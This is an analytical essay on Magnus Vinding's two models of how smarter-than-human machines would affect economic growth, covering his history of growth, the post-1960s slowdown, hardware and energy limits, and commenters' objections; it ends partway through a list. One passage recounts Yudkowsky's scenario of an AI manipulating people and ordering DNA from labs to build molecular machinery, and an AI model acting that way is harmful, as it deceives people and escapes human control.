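# Magnus Vinding's two models of intelligence and future growth

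## The two models and what depends on the choice between them

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have expected that machines that think better than people would design still better machines, and that technology would then advance faster than ever before. In November 2022, the philosopher Magnus Vinding compared two models of how such machines would affect economic growth in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Model 1 treats human cognitive ability as by far the main bottleneck to growth. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the other inputs are. Under this model, growth explodes once machines think better than people. Model 2 treats human cognitive ability as one bottleneck among many, so growth continues roughly along existing trends even after machines surpass people. Vinding finds Model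 2 more plausible.

Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen and has written several books, including *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he left in 2026 to do independent research. The post takes up an argument from his earlier book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024). He had also explained in an earlier podcast interview why AI progress would probably be gradual and spread out (Docker, 2021, *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*).

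The book's best example comes from Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist whom Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses computers to design microprocessors. Better processors make those computers faster, so Intel can run more detailed simulations and hand more of the design work to software, which makes the next processors better still. This is recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's output improves the system that produced it. Yet Intel's growth was slowing when Naam wrote about it in 2010, and so was Google's. Vinding adds that such companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents worked on software tomorrow, limits on chip production and energy would soon slow them down. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible therefore depends on whether the whole economy can grow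 explosively.

Intel's loop, though, always depended on hundreds of human engineers, whose brains did not improve from one generation of chips to the next. A believer in Model 1 would expect slow progress from such a loop, and would say that replacing the engineers is what would change the pace. So the example shows that self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth on its own, but not what would happen without the engineers. Naam has another argument that would apply even without them. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between a journalist, Dvorsky and Naam, he observed that on many hard computing problems, exponentially more processing power yields something like linear progress.

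### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding traces much of the disagreement to the word "intelligence". He uses "Intelligence 1" for individual cognitive abilities, which is the everyday meaning and roughly what IQ tests are meant to measure. "Intelligence 2" is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which includes Intelligence 1 but is broader. Sending a spaceship to the Moon, for example, takes brilliant engineers, but also foundries, fuel, launch pads and an organisation able to pay for them. The two models give different answers to three questions.

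| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How large a part of Intelligence 2 is Intelligence 1? | Very large | Rather modest |
| How much of a bottleneck to growth is human cognitive ability? | By far the main one | A significant one among many |
| How suddenly will machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Perhaps in months or weeks | Over many decades, or even centuries |

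Vinding presents the models as opposite ends of a spectrum. He grants that the three questions are not identical, though he expects a person's answers to them to go together. But a model could easily be right on one question and wrong on another. For example, machines might surpass people at nearly every cognitive task within five years while a shortage of factories and power stations held growth at 3 percent. Model 2 would then be wrong about suddenness but right about growth, so rapid progress in AI cannot settle the dispute by itself.

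The novelist William Hertling took another mixed position in a reply to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014). Hertling agreed that no AI would surpass humanity within days. He calculated that an AI that takes up 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, at twelve hours an idea, would need 1.4 years for one round. But people can copy a program, and Hertling expected cheaper computing to turn the first such AI into a civilisation of them within twenty years. This is slower growth than Model 1 predicts, but still far from business as usual.

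### One history, two measures

Vinding traces both models across five dates. Model 1 tracks the share of human cognitive abilities at which machines beat people. Model 2 tracks how much external tools contribute to technological progress relative to people.

In 20,000 BC, people had few tools and almost no growth. Machines didn't outperform people at anything, so Model 1's measure was zero, while on Model 2 tools already accounted for a meaningful part of the little progress there was. By 1500, there were thousands of times more people, though output per person was only about 50 percent higher. Model 1's measure was still zero, but Model 2's had risen considerably because harvesting tools, mining tools and scientific instruments largely determined which further tools people could build. Vinding considers this a form of recursive self-improvement too, one that happens gradually across the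 whole stock of tools.

By 1950 the population has grown more than fivefold and output per person more than tenfold. Machines have begun to outdo people at a few narrow tasks, such as calculating the digits of pi, but this barely changes Model 1's measure. Vinding illustrates how far Model 2's measure has risen by imagining the world of 1950 without combustion engines or telecommunications. Growth would turn negative and stay negative until somebody reinvented them and they were widely used again. In 2020 the world economy is more than ten times its 1950 size. Model 1's measure is now rising with programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than any human, and the language model GPT-3. Under Model 2, people have become one node in a network of tools, perhaps still the largest, and machines already do much of the calculation, design and manufacturing behind each new technology.

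The two models give different forecasts for 2040, a date Vinding picks only for illustration. Under Model 1, AI systems have by then surpassed virtually all human cognitive abilities and become the limiting factor on growth. Because they keep improving, the economy doubles in months or weeks. Under Model 2, growth is similar to that of recent decades, even if machines outperform people at every cognitive task, because manufacturing and energy still constrain it.

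Vinding thinks the long historical record favours Model 2. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, and some groups back then may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Tools and culture changed enormously, so he infers that they removed the constraints that mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that farming, science and computers brought gains even though nobody could use those gains to make their brain larger or faster. An AI could, so its growth should be far steeper than anything in human history.

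The evidence about brains cannot decide between the two models. Nobody disputes that growth can speed up while brains stay the same, but brains may still have been limiting growth throughout. Vinding's better argument is that cognitive ability has varied, since computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth has slowed since the 1960s.

### How fast is explosive?

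People on both sides use "explosive" to describe vastly different growth rates. An economy growing at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100 percent | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months | about a billion billion times |

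The world economy grew at about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. The figure in the last row comes from six doublings in a year, which multiply the economy by 64. A doubling every week would mean growth of more than 400 quadrillion percent a year. Rates like these could only last a short time, as the right-hand column shows.

The 30 percent row is the threshold that the researcher Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report, which put the chance of growth above that rate before 2100 at more than 10 percent. Vinding remarks that 30 percent is far closer to present growth than to the rates Model 1 implies. That is true in percentage points, but the comparison is more even in doubling times. An economy growing at 30 percent doubles about nine times as fast as today's and about one-sixteenth as fast as one that doubles every two months. Davidson's threshold falls in the wide gap between the two models, so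 a person who expects 30 percent growth can't comfortably accept either.

"Growth explosion", in the sense of a doubling in a year or less, covers only the bottom two rows. Vinding gives a probability of less than 20 percent, with no date attached, to recursively self-improving AI making the economy double in under a year. This is only modestly sceptical, because a probability close to 20 percent would be high for an event of that size. The estimate does not cover growth of 30 percent.

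### Who holds which view

Vinding offers the models as loose approximations of what real people believe. Under Model 1 he places I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, along with Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Anna Salamon. Vinge is an especially clear example, since he describes an "exponential runaway" that might come "in the blink of an eye" in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

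Vinding places Naam, Max More, Theodore Modis, Tim Tyler, Bryan Caplan and François Chollet under Model 2. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, an essay on Tyler's website, grants that technology will transform human life, as it has before, but describes the process as growth with no single takeoff date. The philosopher David Thorstad would also fit under Model 2. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that the case for AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions.

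The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler doubt that a single self-improving system will far outpace everything else. They expect many AI systems and industries to develop together, much as in Model 2. But they still think explosively fast growth is quite likely, so they fit neither list.

Yudkowsky had described a position of this kind using an analogy with a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction builds slowly, and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. For AI, *k* is the return on reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement. In the middle case, "intelligence combustion", no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles every month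 to a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation. The view starts from premises close to Model 2's but still ends in a growth explosion.

Yudkowsky does not fit Model 1 neatly, because he separates the intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. His thesis is about how quickly an AI can make itself smarter, and world output might lag well behind.

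### What Yudkowsky means by the word

A commenter on the post raised a different problem with placing Yudkowsky near Model 1: he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which sounds like Intelligence 2. Vinding replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and that his point was about how closely people equate the two kinds of intelligence. People near Model 1 consider them almost equivalent, while people near Model 2 see cognitive ability as a modest part of Intelligence 2, alongside a vast set of tools.

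Another commenter doubted that the definition describes how Yudkowsky argues. Yudkowsky warns of a superintelligent algorithm with at least a little ability to influence the world. If "superintelligent" meant Intelligence 2, the warning would make no sense, since a system with very little influence cannot achieve a wide range of goals. Yudkowsky's later scenarios also depend mostly on cognitive ability, as when an AI manipulates somebody into building a nanofactory with existing technology. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky measures intelligence by what it achieves, and is so confident that thinking ability is enough to achieve goals that he often sees no need to distinguish the two.

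In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky defines optimisation as the power to steer the future towards preferred outcomes, which is Intelligence 2. But his examples of improved cognition are a better game of chess, a more persuasive argument, a circuit diagram and a DNA sequence, all of which a mind can produce without owning a factory. In his fast scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. The AI turns Intelligence 1 into Intelligence 2 in days by using other people's tools. Vinding would expect that conversion to take much longer. This disagreement is about engineering, so no definition will resolve it. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that his own definition might be the wrong one for this debate.

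Other sources also differ in how they use the term. *General intelligence*, the reference page the first commenter pointed to, describes a widely applicable "cognitive capacity", which is nearer to Intelligence 1. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) is nearer to Intelligence 2. It denies that general intelligence is a unified capacity and defines it by how many kinds of goals a system can reach, and in how many kinds of settings.

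The scenarios matter apart from the dispute over terminology, because if an AI could do great harm by persuasion and design alone, it could do so even while the world economy grew at 3 percent a year. Vinding accepts that avoiding catastrophic AI outcomes may deserve top priority under either model.

### Does Model 1 deserve priority anyway?

Someone who thinks Model 2 is more likely might still want to prepare mainly for Model 1, arguing that its scenarios matter so much more that they should take priority at any plausible credence. With 20 percent on Model 1 and 80 percent on Model 2, prioritizing Model 1 makes sense only if an hour spent on it would do at least four times as much good, if Model 1 is true, as an hour spent on Model 2 would do if Model 2 is true. With 5 percent on Model 1, it must do at least nineteen times as much. In most of his replies, Vinding argues that the actual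 ratio is lower than proponents of this view suppose.

Vinding argues that near-term growth has little effect on the size of the future. If a civilisation from Earth eventually spreads through space at close to the speed of light, growing at 3 percent a year until then, instead of as fast as physics allows, delays the expansion by a few hundred years or at most a few thousand. Over the ages that follow, a small difference in how good that civilisation is outweighs the delay. The argument works whichever model is likelier, though it assumes that the colonisation happens. It also does not address the main reason people fear a sudden takeoff, which is that a few weeks might fix the character of everything afterwards, the thing Vinding says matters most.

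Vinding replies that slower futures also carry risks of lock-in, meaning that a bad state of affairs can become practically irreversible. This point, too, matters even if Model 2 isn't the more likely model. But he gives little support for it. He offers no worked example, and elsewhere in the post he lists the worst lock-in dynamics under Model 2, and how they might arise, as a subject for research.

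Vinding suggests that interventions are more tractable under Model 2, because gradual change makes their effects easier to predict and leaves more time to find good ones. He also sees less danger of accidentally making things much worse, for instance by creating suffering on a vast scale. These claims are conditional on Model 2, so they don't depend on how probable it is. But if decades remain, later people can do much of the work with better information, whereas anyone preparing for a Model 1 scenario has to finish before it begins. Vinding does not discuss this, and it seems the most serious gap in his case.

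The most modest reply is that Model 2 may deserve more attention even if Model 1 should come first. Perhaps people working on long-term AI outcomes now split their attention 80/20 in favour of Model 1 when 60/40 would be better. Twenty of every hundred people would then switch, doubling the effort on Model 2 and cutting the effort on Model 1 by a quarter. For this reply to hold, Model 2 need only be likely enough to deserve 40 percent of the attention. Vinding offers the percentages as an example, without a survey to support them, so the strength of the reply depends on one's own impression of where the effort goes.

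The simplest reply is that people should mostly prepare for what will probably happen. It is the only reply that requires Model 2 to be more likely than Model 1. It is weak as long as Model 1 scenarios seem twenty times as important as Model 2 scenarios. But if the arguments about the size of the future and about lock-in succeed, the stakes are roughly equal, and what to prepare for depends almost entirely on which model is more likely.

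Vinding also worries that talk of priorities can distort judgement, because someone who has decided that one scenario matters most has less reason to find out which is most likely, and may start to mistake importance for probability. He cites research on "belief digitization", the tendency to ignore a less plausible hypothesis entirely when reasoning, even after granting that it deserves real weight. These concerns apply whichever model is true, and they apply equally to readers persuaded by Vinding, who might treat his "less than 20 percent" as zero.

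Anyone who moves towards Model 2 has reason to pay less attention to the design of individual AI systems and more to institutions, norms and values. Vinding means political institutions generally, including those that have nothing to do with AI. He thinks these can influence all actors at once when many of them share power and growth. Two months before the post, his *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022) criticised the quick step from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that technical safety research on fast takeoffs is the best response.

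The forum post *The future will be weirder than that* argues that there is no such gradual world to plan for. It says that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will bring Dyson spheres (structures that capture a star's whole output) and digital minds, with no plausible middle ground. If so, work that is useful only under Model 2 is largely wasted unless AI progress slows down.

Vinding also has a second reason for his interest in values, which would hold even if that objection were right. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he judges that preventing horrific futures under human control is roughly as urgent as preventing them under AI control, and he doubts that human control is clearly safer when it comes to extreme suffering. A person who holds that view has reason to work on human values and institutions at any rate of growth.

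## Falling growth rates as evidence for Model 2

Vinding's reasons for thinking Model 2 more likely come largely from economic history. He considers each reason weak on its own but the whole set fairly compelling, so it matters whether they are independent. Two of his main arguments, about superhuman computers and about the growth rate itself, both depend on the slowdown in growth since the 1960s. If the slowdown has a cause that AI would remove, both arguments weaken. His argument about the human brain does not depend on the slowdown.

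### Brains and the number of people

Because human brains have barely changed in 20,000 years, Vinding infers that tools and culture removed the constraints that mattered. But only inborn talents have stayed almost the same, and he distinguishes these from abilities in a footnote. Someone born in 20,000 BC could presumably have learned algebra, but nobody had invented it yet. Writing, number systems and schools have since increased what a single mind can do. Vinding defines Intelligence 1 by abilities rather than inborn talents, so it has risen a good deal, even if culture caused the rise.

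The conclusion also requires that nothing else important changed. But the human population grew thousands of times larger, and the total amount of human thinking grew with it. With more people, it is more likely that somebody invents the plough, which everybody else can then copy. A supporter of Model 1 can therefore argue that growth sped up because people were doing more thinking in total, and that running many copies of an AI would add even more.

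Vinding could answer that better farming tools fed the extra people, so the tools came first. That is fair, but it means tools and population each made more of the other possible, and it's hard to say which one limited growth. His figures for output per person support his case slightly better. Population grew by a far larger factor before 1500 than between 1500 and 1950, yet output per person rose far more in the later period. The usual explanation is that families in the earlier period used extra food to raise more children, which kept output per person nearly flat while total output grew. If so, we can learn little from the early figures about how much the extra minds contributed.

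### Superhuman machines in a slowing economy

In Model 1, human cognitive ability is the main limit on growth, which seems to imply that machines that exceed it should speed growth up. Computers have long outdone people at calculation and memory, and they do a growing share of research. Vinding's examples include computer-assisted proofs and supercomputer calculations that narrow down the possible theories of gravity. Yet growth has slowed. He tentatively infers that each further gain in superhuman software adds less to growth than the one before.

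One reply is that growth may depend less on calculation and memory than on a particular set of other abilities, such as strategic planning and writing code, and may stay ordinary until machines surpass people at all of them. Vinding takes this reply seriously, but he asks why these abilities should set off an explosion in growth when calculation did not. He suspects that computers have already made the easiest gains, and he doubts that better planning would speed up hardware manufacturing much.

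The reply is stronger than Vinding allows, given his own idea of a bottleneck. A research project needs calculation, but it also needs somebody to choose the problem and notice when a result looks odd. If a computer makes the calculation almost instant, the project still takes as long as the other steps do. We would therefore expect seventy years of superhuman arithmetic with ordinary growth if the bottleneck were the abilities in which computers have not yet surpassed humans, but also if it were factories and power stations. The record does count against a simpler form of Model 1, in which every newly surpassed ability raises growth a little.

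### Three doublings

The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1950s and 1960s, and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. A straight line fits the yearly figures badly, as Vinding admits, but the trend is clearly downward. The dispute is only about the growth rate, because the economy still adds more output each year than it used to. Three percent of an economy eight times as large is nearly five times as much as 5 percent of the old one.

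In his most original argument, Vinding measures the slowdown over doublings of the economy instead of years. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, world output doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, growing an average of 0.09 percent a year. Growth was much faster in the Industrial Revolution that followed. Output again doubled about three times between 1960 and 2021, growing an average of 3.5 percent a year, but this time growth was slower at the end. Vinding puts the underlying rate in 2021 at 2.65 percent, the average for 2015 to 2022. Apart from short recessions, he finds no earlier run of three doublings after which growth was lower.

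Estimates of ancient output are too rough for fine comparisons. If output in 600 BC was twice DeLong's figure, the economy doubled only twice by 1715. But Vinding's argument requires much less precision. Growth was far below 1 percent a year for nearly all of history and above 5 percent by 1960, and no plausible error in the ancient figures would change this.

The small number of cases is a bigger problem. On Vinding's figures, world output grew more than fiftyfold between 1500 and 1950, or about six doublings. The best-documented centuries before the slowdown therefore contain only two separate runs of three doublings. Overlapping runs add little, since they share most of their years. The slowdown is also a single case, so calling it "unprecedented" means less than it would after fifty earlier runs.

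Counting in doublings also means comparing six decades with twenty-three centuries. Sixty-year slowdowns may have happened many times in the ancient world without showing up in the estimates. Vinding thinks doublings are the more relevant measure. One good reason to agree is that an economy that has grown eightfold has had eight times the resources to put into better tools, however long the growth took. But growth also depends on some things that take a fixed number of years. A person needs about twenty years to grow up and train, however fast the economy grows.

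Vinding uses the comparison mainly to rebut Robin Hanson, who argued from earlier accelerations that another, faster mode of growth may be coming. It works well as a rebuttal because Hanson also relied mostly on DeLong's estimates, so anyone who finds them too poor to support Vinding's argument should also discount Hanson's.

The slowdown also fits poorly with a model that David Roodman built for the funder Open Philanthropy. Without its random shocks, the model is *g* = *sY*ᴮ, where *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is the size of the economy, and *s* and *B* are constants. The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. Three doublings make *Y* eight times as large, which should multiply the growth rate by 8 to the power 0.55, or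 about 3.1. Growth was 5 percent in the 1960s, so under this model it should now be close to 16 percent.

This calculation exaggerates the misfit, because growth before 1970 was already high by the model's standards. The pattern of the errors is better evidence of a misfit. Vinding pointed out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) that growth rates from 1600 to 1970 lie almost entirely in the upper part of the range the model allows, while those from 1980 to 2019 all lie in the lower part and generally fall further over time. Random shocks should not produce this pattern. Roodman acknowledged that recent growth had been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

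Vinding suggests that a curve rising to a peak around 1960 and then falling would fit better. It no doubt would, but matching the peak doesn't count in the curve's favor, because the curve was chosen after the peak was known. Roodman still thinks the accelerating model deserves some weight, because even a small chance that it is right makes extreme growth much more likely than conventional forecasts imply.

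### Fewer children and harder ideas

The main rival explanation for the slowdown is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke once richer families had fewer children. A commenter on Vinding's post raised this explanation and linked to an essay arguing that AI could restore the loop, because money can buy AI systems that do research, much as food once supported human researchers. Vinding calls this by far the most plausible way for growth to explode, though he doubts that hardware could expand fast enough.

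Slower population growth directly explains part of the slowdown. The world's population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World*, and by a little over 1 percent in the 2010s. That accounts for nearly one percentage point of the fall from 5 percent to 3. The rest is slower growth in output per person, from about 3 percent a year to less than 2. Demography could also explain some of that, since fewer births eventually mean fewer researchers. But Vinding points out that productivity growth in the United States declined slightly over several decades while the effective number of researchers rose steeply. Each new idea seems to take more work than it used to.

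He also relies on graphs in which innovations per person fall about fivefold. These come from an analysis of Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science and discovery, and the same commenter doubted that the book could support them. Asimov may have missed recent discoveries, or left them out because their importance wasn't yet clear. Discoveries have also spread over many more fields and become harder for one writer to follow. These gaps would make recent decades look less innovative than they were.

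The fall in innovation per person starts around 1900, some sixty years before growth peaked. Vinding thinks this is consistent, because a growing population can make up for the fall for a while. He adds that people after 1950 had computers to help them think, so the decline relative to total effort is steeper than the graphs show. Both points seem right, but the first also supports his opponents' case. If a growing population could speed up growth for sixty years while innovation per person fell, a large enough population of AI researchers might do the same.

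The commenter also objected that progress always looks like picking the low-hanging fruit. Someone in the year 0 could have called farming, cities and trade unrepeatable gains and predicted slower growth from then on, and would have been wrong because more and more people kept looking for new ideas. Vinding replied that nobody in the year 0 had just seen growth fall across three doublings, and that the extra searching no longer seems to be enough.

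Vinding had a similar exchange in 2021 with Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that, from current economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Evidence specific to AI raised his estimate to somewhat above half. Vinding answered that new scientific insights per person had fallen so sharply that even digital people (minds running on computers) might not be enough to cause an explosion. Karnofsky replied that the growth models he used already include ideas becoming harder to find, and asked for a more specific, quantitative argument.

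Karnofsky is right that one shouldn't count the same fact against him twice. His model could include the difficulty and still underestimate it, but Vinding gave no estimate of his own to show that it does. They barely disagree about what the trends imply, and nearly all of their disagreement is about AI. Karnofsky's 5 to 10 percent is consistent with Vinding's "less than 20 percent" for a doubling in under a year, though the estimates do not cover exactly the same event.

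### Growth since 2022

Vinding published the post in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the years since then offer a small test. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) gives world growth at purchasing power parity and at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity adjusts for differences in prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. Vinding's figures come from World Bank data at market exchange rates, so the right-hand column is the one to compare with his 3 percent.

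| Year | Growth at purchasing power parity | Growth at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.8 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 2023 | 3.3 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 2024 | 3.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 2025 | 3.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 percent | 2.6 percent |

Later forecasts are much the same. In October the IMF still expected 3.1 percent for 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The World Bank (2026) forecast 2.5 percent for 2026 and 2.8 percent for 2027. The 2027 figure is 0.4 percentage points below the average of the 2010s. The Bank expects the 2020s to be the worst decade for growth since the 1960s, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The most recent forecast, from the OECD on 4 December, is 3.2 percent for 2026 and 3.3 percent for each of the next two years, according to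 Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

AI improved greatly over the same years. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

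Someone who accepted Model 2 in 2022 would have correctly predicted growth of about 3 percent, perhaps slightly less. Under the simpler form of Model 1, growth should have begun to rise. But growth of 3 percent is also unsurprising under the form of Model 1 in which growth doesn't rise until machines surpass the right set of abilities.

World growth is also a poor measure of AI's effect so far. In 2026, war in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised energy prices and reduced growth, while the AI boom increased it. Much of the boom's contribution comes from spending on chips and data centres, which would raise growth for a time even if AI made nobody more productive. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. World growth at market exchange rates fell by 0.6 points between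 2022 and 2023 alone, so ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an effect of the size the OECD estimates.

Software is a better place to look, because writing code is one of the abilities Vinding named as a possible trigger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" described their study in September 2026. The gap between coding and releases is what a bottleneck would produce, and it is some of the best recent evidence for Model 2.

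Whether better AI would help depends on what the bottleneck was, though. If people could not review the code or decide what to build quickly enough, human cognitive ability was still the limit, and better AI might remove it. If users had no time for more software or did not want it, a cleverer programmer would not help. The drop from coding to releases could fit the first explanation, while the flat downloads point more towards the second.

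AI's capabilities take time to affect economic output, which makes all these figures harder to interpret. Fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day at work, according to Xinhua's report on the OECD's outlook, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* says that AI, new energy systems and closer regional integration could together bring "transformative progress" in the 2030s. A supporter of Model 2 would treat slow adoption as one more bottleneck, which will remain when the next AI model is released. A supporter of Model 1 would expect it to last only until AI can run a whole firm, because a new firm run by AI would have no existing practices to change.

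## Physical limits, hardware and the scaling of AI

Vinding doubts that better software could make growth explode, mainly because even a firm with no human workers would need chips, machines and electricity. Factories make chips with other machines, and he thinks the quality of those machines limits production more than any lack of information does. Better planning alone would probably not, therefore, make hardware improve faster than it did in its best decades. Software has also tended to improve only as fast as the hardware it runs on, so he expects slower hardware progress to slow software too.

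Vinding makes a similar argument about energy. The growth rates of world output and world energy use have risen and fallen together, so an explosion in one probably requires an explosion in the other, and growth in energy production has been slowing for decades. But this correlation does not show which drives the other. Factories use more power when business is good, so energy use would follow output even if nobody were short of energy.

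Construction time is a better reason to think that hardware and energy would hold growth back. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the economy doubled every two months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Such growth is hardly possible unless construction becomes vastly faster. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would be only about 70 percent larger after two years, so construction time matters much less.

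### The fastest supercomputers

Vinding's main evidence about hardware comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. In 2022 the fastest machine was about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. Vinding pointed out in 2021 that all 500 machines together were slower than that trend implied for the fastest one alone.

The gap has since grown from tenfold to about a hundredfold. The fastest machine performed about 60 billion calculations a second in June 1993 and about 34 million billion in June 2013, so the record nearly doubled every year. At that pace it would now be about 240 exaflops, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The actual record is 2.198 exaflops, set by LineShine in Shenzhen, according to TOP500 (2026). Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese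 supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4 percent in six months, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the same list.

But TOP500 leaves out most of the machines that matter for AI. Owners choose whether to submit a machine, and the test uses very precise arithmetic that AI doesn't need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 AI systems and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. That is faster than the TOP500 record grew even in its best two decades. 翁 reports that the ranking's organisers think growth has moved to AI data centres. The slowdown Vinding describes is therefore real for scientific supercomputers, but poor evidence about the hardware that would drive an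 AI explosion.

Vinding's argument from Moore's law has fared only a little better. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinding expected it to reach its ceiling around 2025, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom and electrons start to leak through its barriers well before it gets that small. He expected progress to slow gradually before then, and he noted that processor clock speeds, storage prices and computations per joule were all improving more slowly than before. He thought it optimistic to expect computing power per dollar to double every two years. Epoch AI estimates that, for AI chips, it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

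Some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which lets a chip do more calculations, but they can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

### Gains that happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that many of the great innovations between 1870 and 1970 brought gains that can happen only once. For example, messages now travel at close to the speed of light, so no later invention can make them much faster. Vinding adds, citing the physicist Tom Murphy, that electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and power transmission often work at around 90 percent efficiency, which leaves them little room to improve. When fewer tools can improve, the economy that depends on all of them should grow more slowly.

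Vinding also cites the economist Charles Jones, who attributes most American growth since the 1950s to one-time gains, such as moving workers and money to where they are more useful. Jones attributes only about a fifth to population growth, the one source of growth that can last in his model. But Jones's model also supports Vinding's opponents if AI systems that do research can take the place of extra people.

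A commenter on the post called Murphy's list "seriously cherry picked" and gave examples of technologies that are far from their limits. A perfect heat pump would deliver *T*/Δ*T* units of heat for each unit of electricity, where *T* is the indoor temperature in kelvin and Δ*T* is the difference from the outdoor temperature. At 20°C indoors and 10°C outdoors, this is 293/10, or about 30. Real heat pumps deliver about 4. The table compares the commenter's examples with Vinding's.

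| Technology | Efficiency now | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | About 90 percent | 1.1 times |
| Best solar panels | Above 40 percent | About 2 times |
| Heat pumps | 4 units of heat out of a possible 30 | 7.5 times |
| Rock crushing | About 1 percent | 100 times |
| Growing crops | About 0.1 percent of sunlight becomes food | 1,000 times |

The last column is generous because it assumes perfect efficiency, which no plant could come close to. The commenter also estimated that ordinary computing could become about 100,000 times more efficient. Vinding replied that he had never meant motors to be representative.

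The table refutes any general claim that technological progress is nearly finished, but it gives less support to the idea of a growth explosion. A perfect heat pump would cut the electricity needed for heating once, after which no further gain would be possible. This is a level effect, a one-time rise in the size of the economy rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. For growth to explode, gains like this would have to come in quick succession across many industries.

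Another commenter objected that progress mostly comes from new technologies. Even if motors never improved again, a new source of energy could let people run far more of them. It is also easy to find measures with plenty of room to improve, such as how quickly and cheaply we can move goods around the Earth. Vinding agreed, and said his claim was narrower. Several of the most important measures can't repeat their past gains, and those gains coincided with the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century, so a similar combination of gains is less likely. Solar cells, for instance, have become more than forty times as efficient since the late 1800s and can at most double in efficiency again. He calls this modest evidence, which seems right, though even "modest" may be too strong for the solar example, since the amount of solar power also depends on how many panels people can afford.

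The ultimate limits are much further away. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, cites Murphy's calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth in less than 350 years. Energy use would then be about 3,000 times today's. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than twelve years. Such a limit would therefore end a growth explosion quickly, but it is distant enough that one could still start.

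### More hardware instead of better hardware

The commenter who stressed new technologies also had a more direct answer to all these limits. Chips may never get much better, but people could build far more chip factories and dig far more mines. The argument has four premises:

1. People are currently better than machines at various tasks that growth depends on.
2. It is hard to increase the number of skilled people. Each takes about twenty years to raise and train and works about eight hours a day, and nobody can invest money in creating more of them and expect a return.
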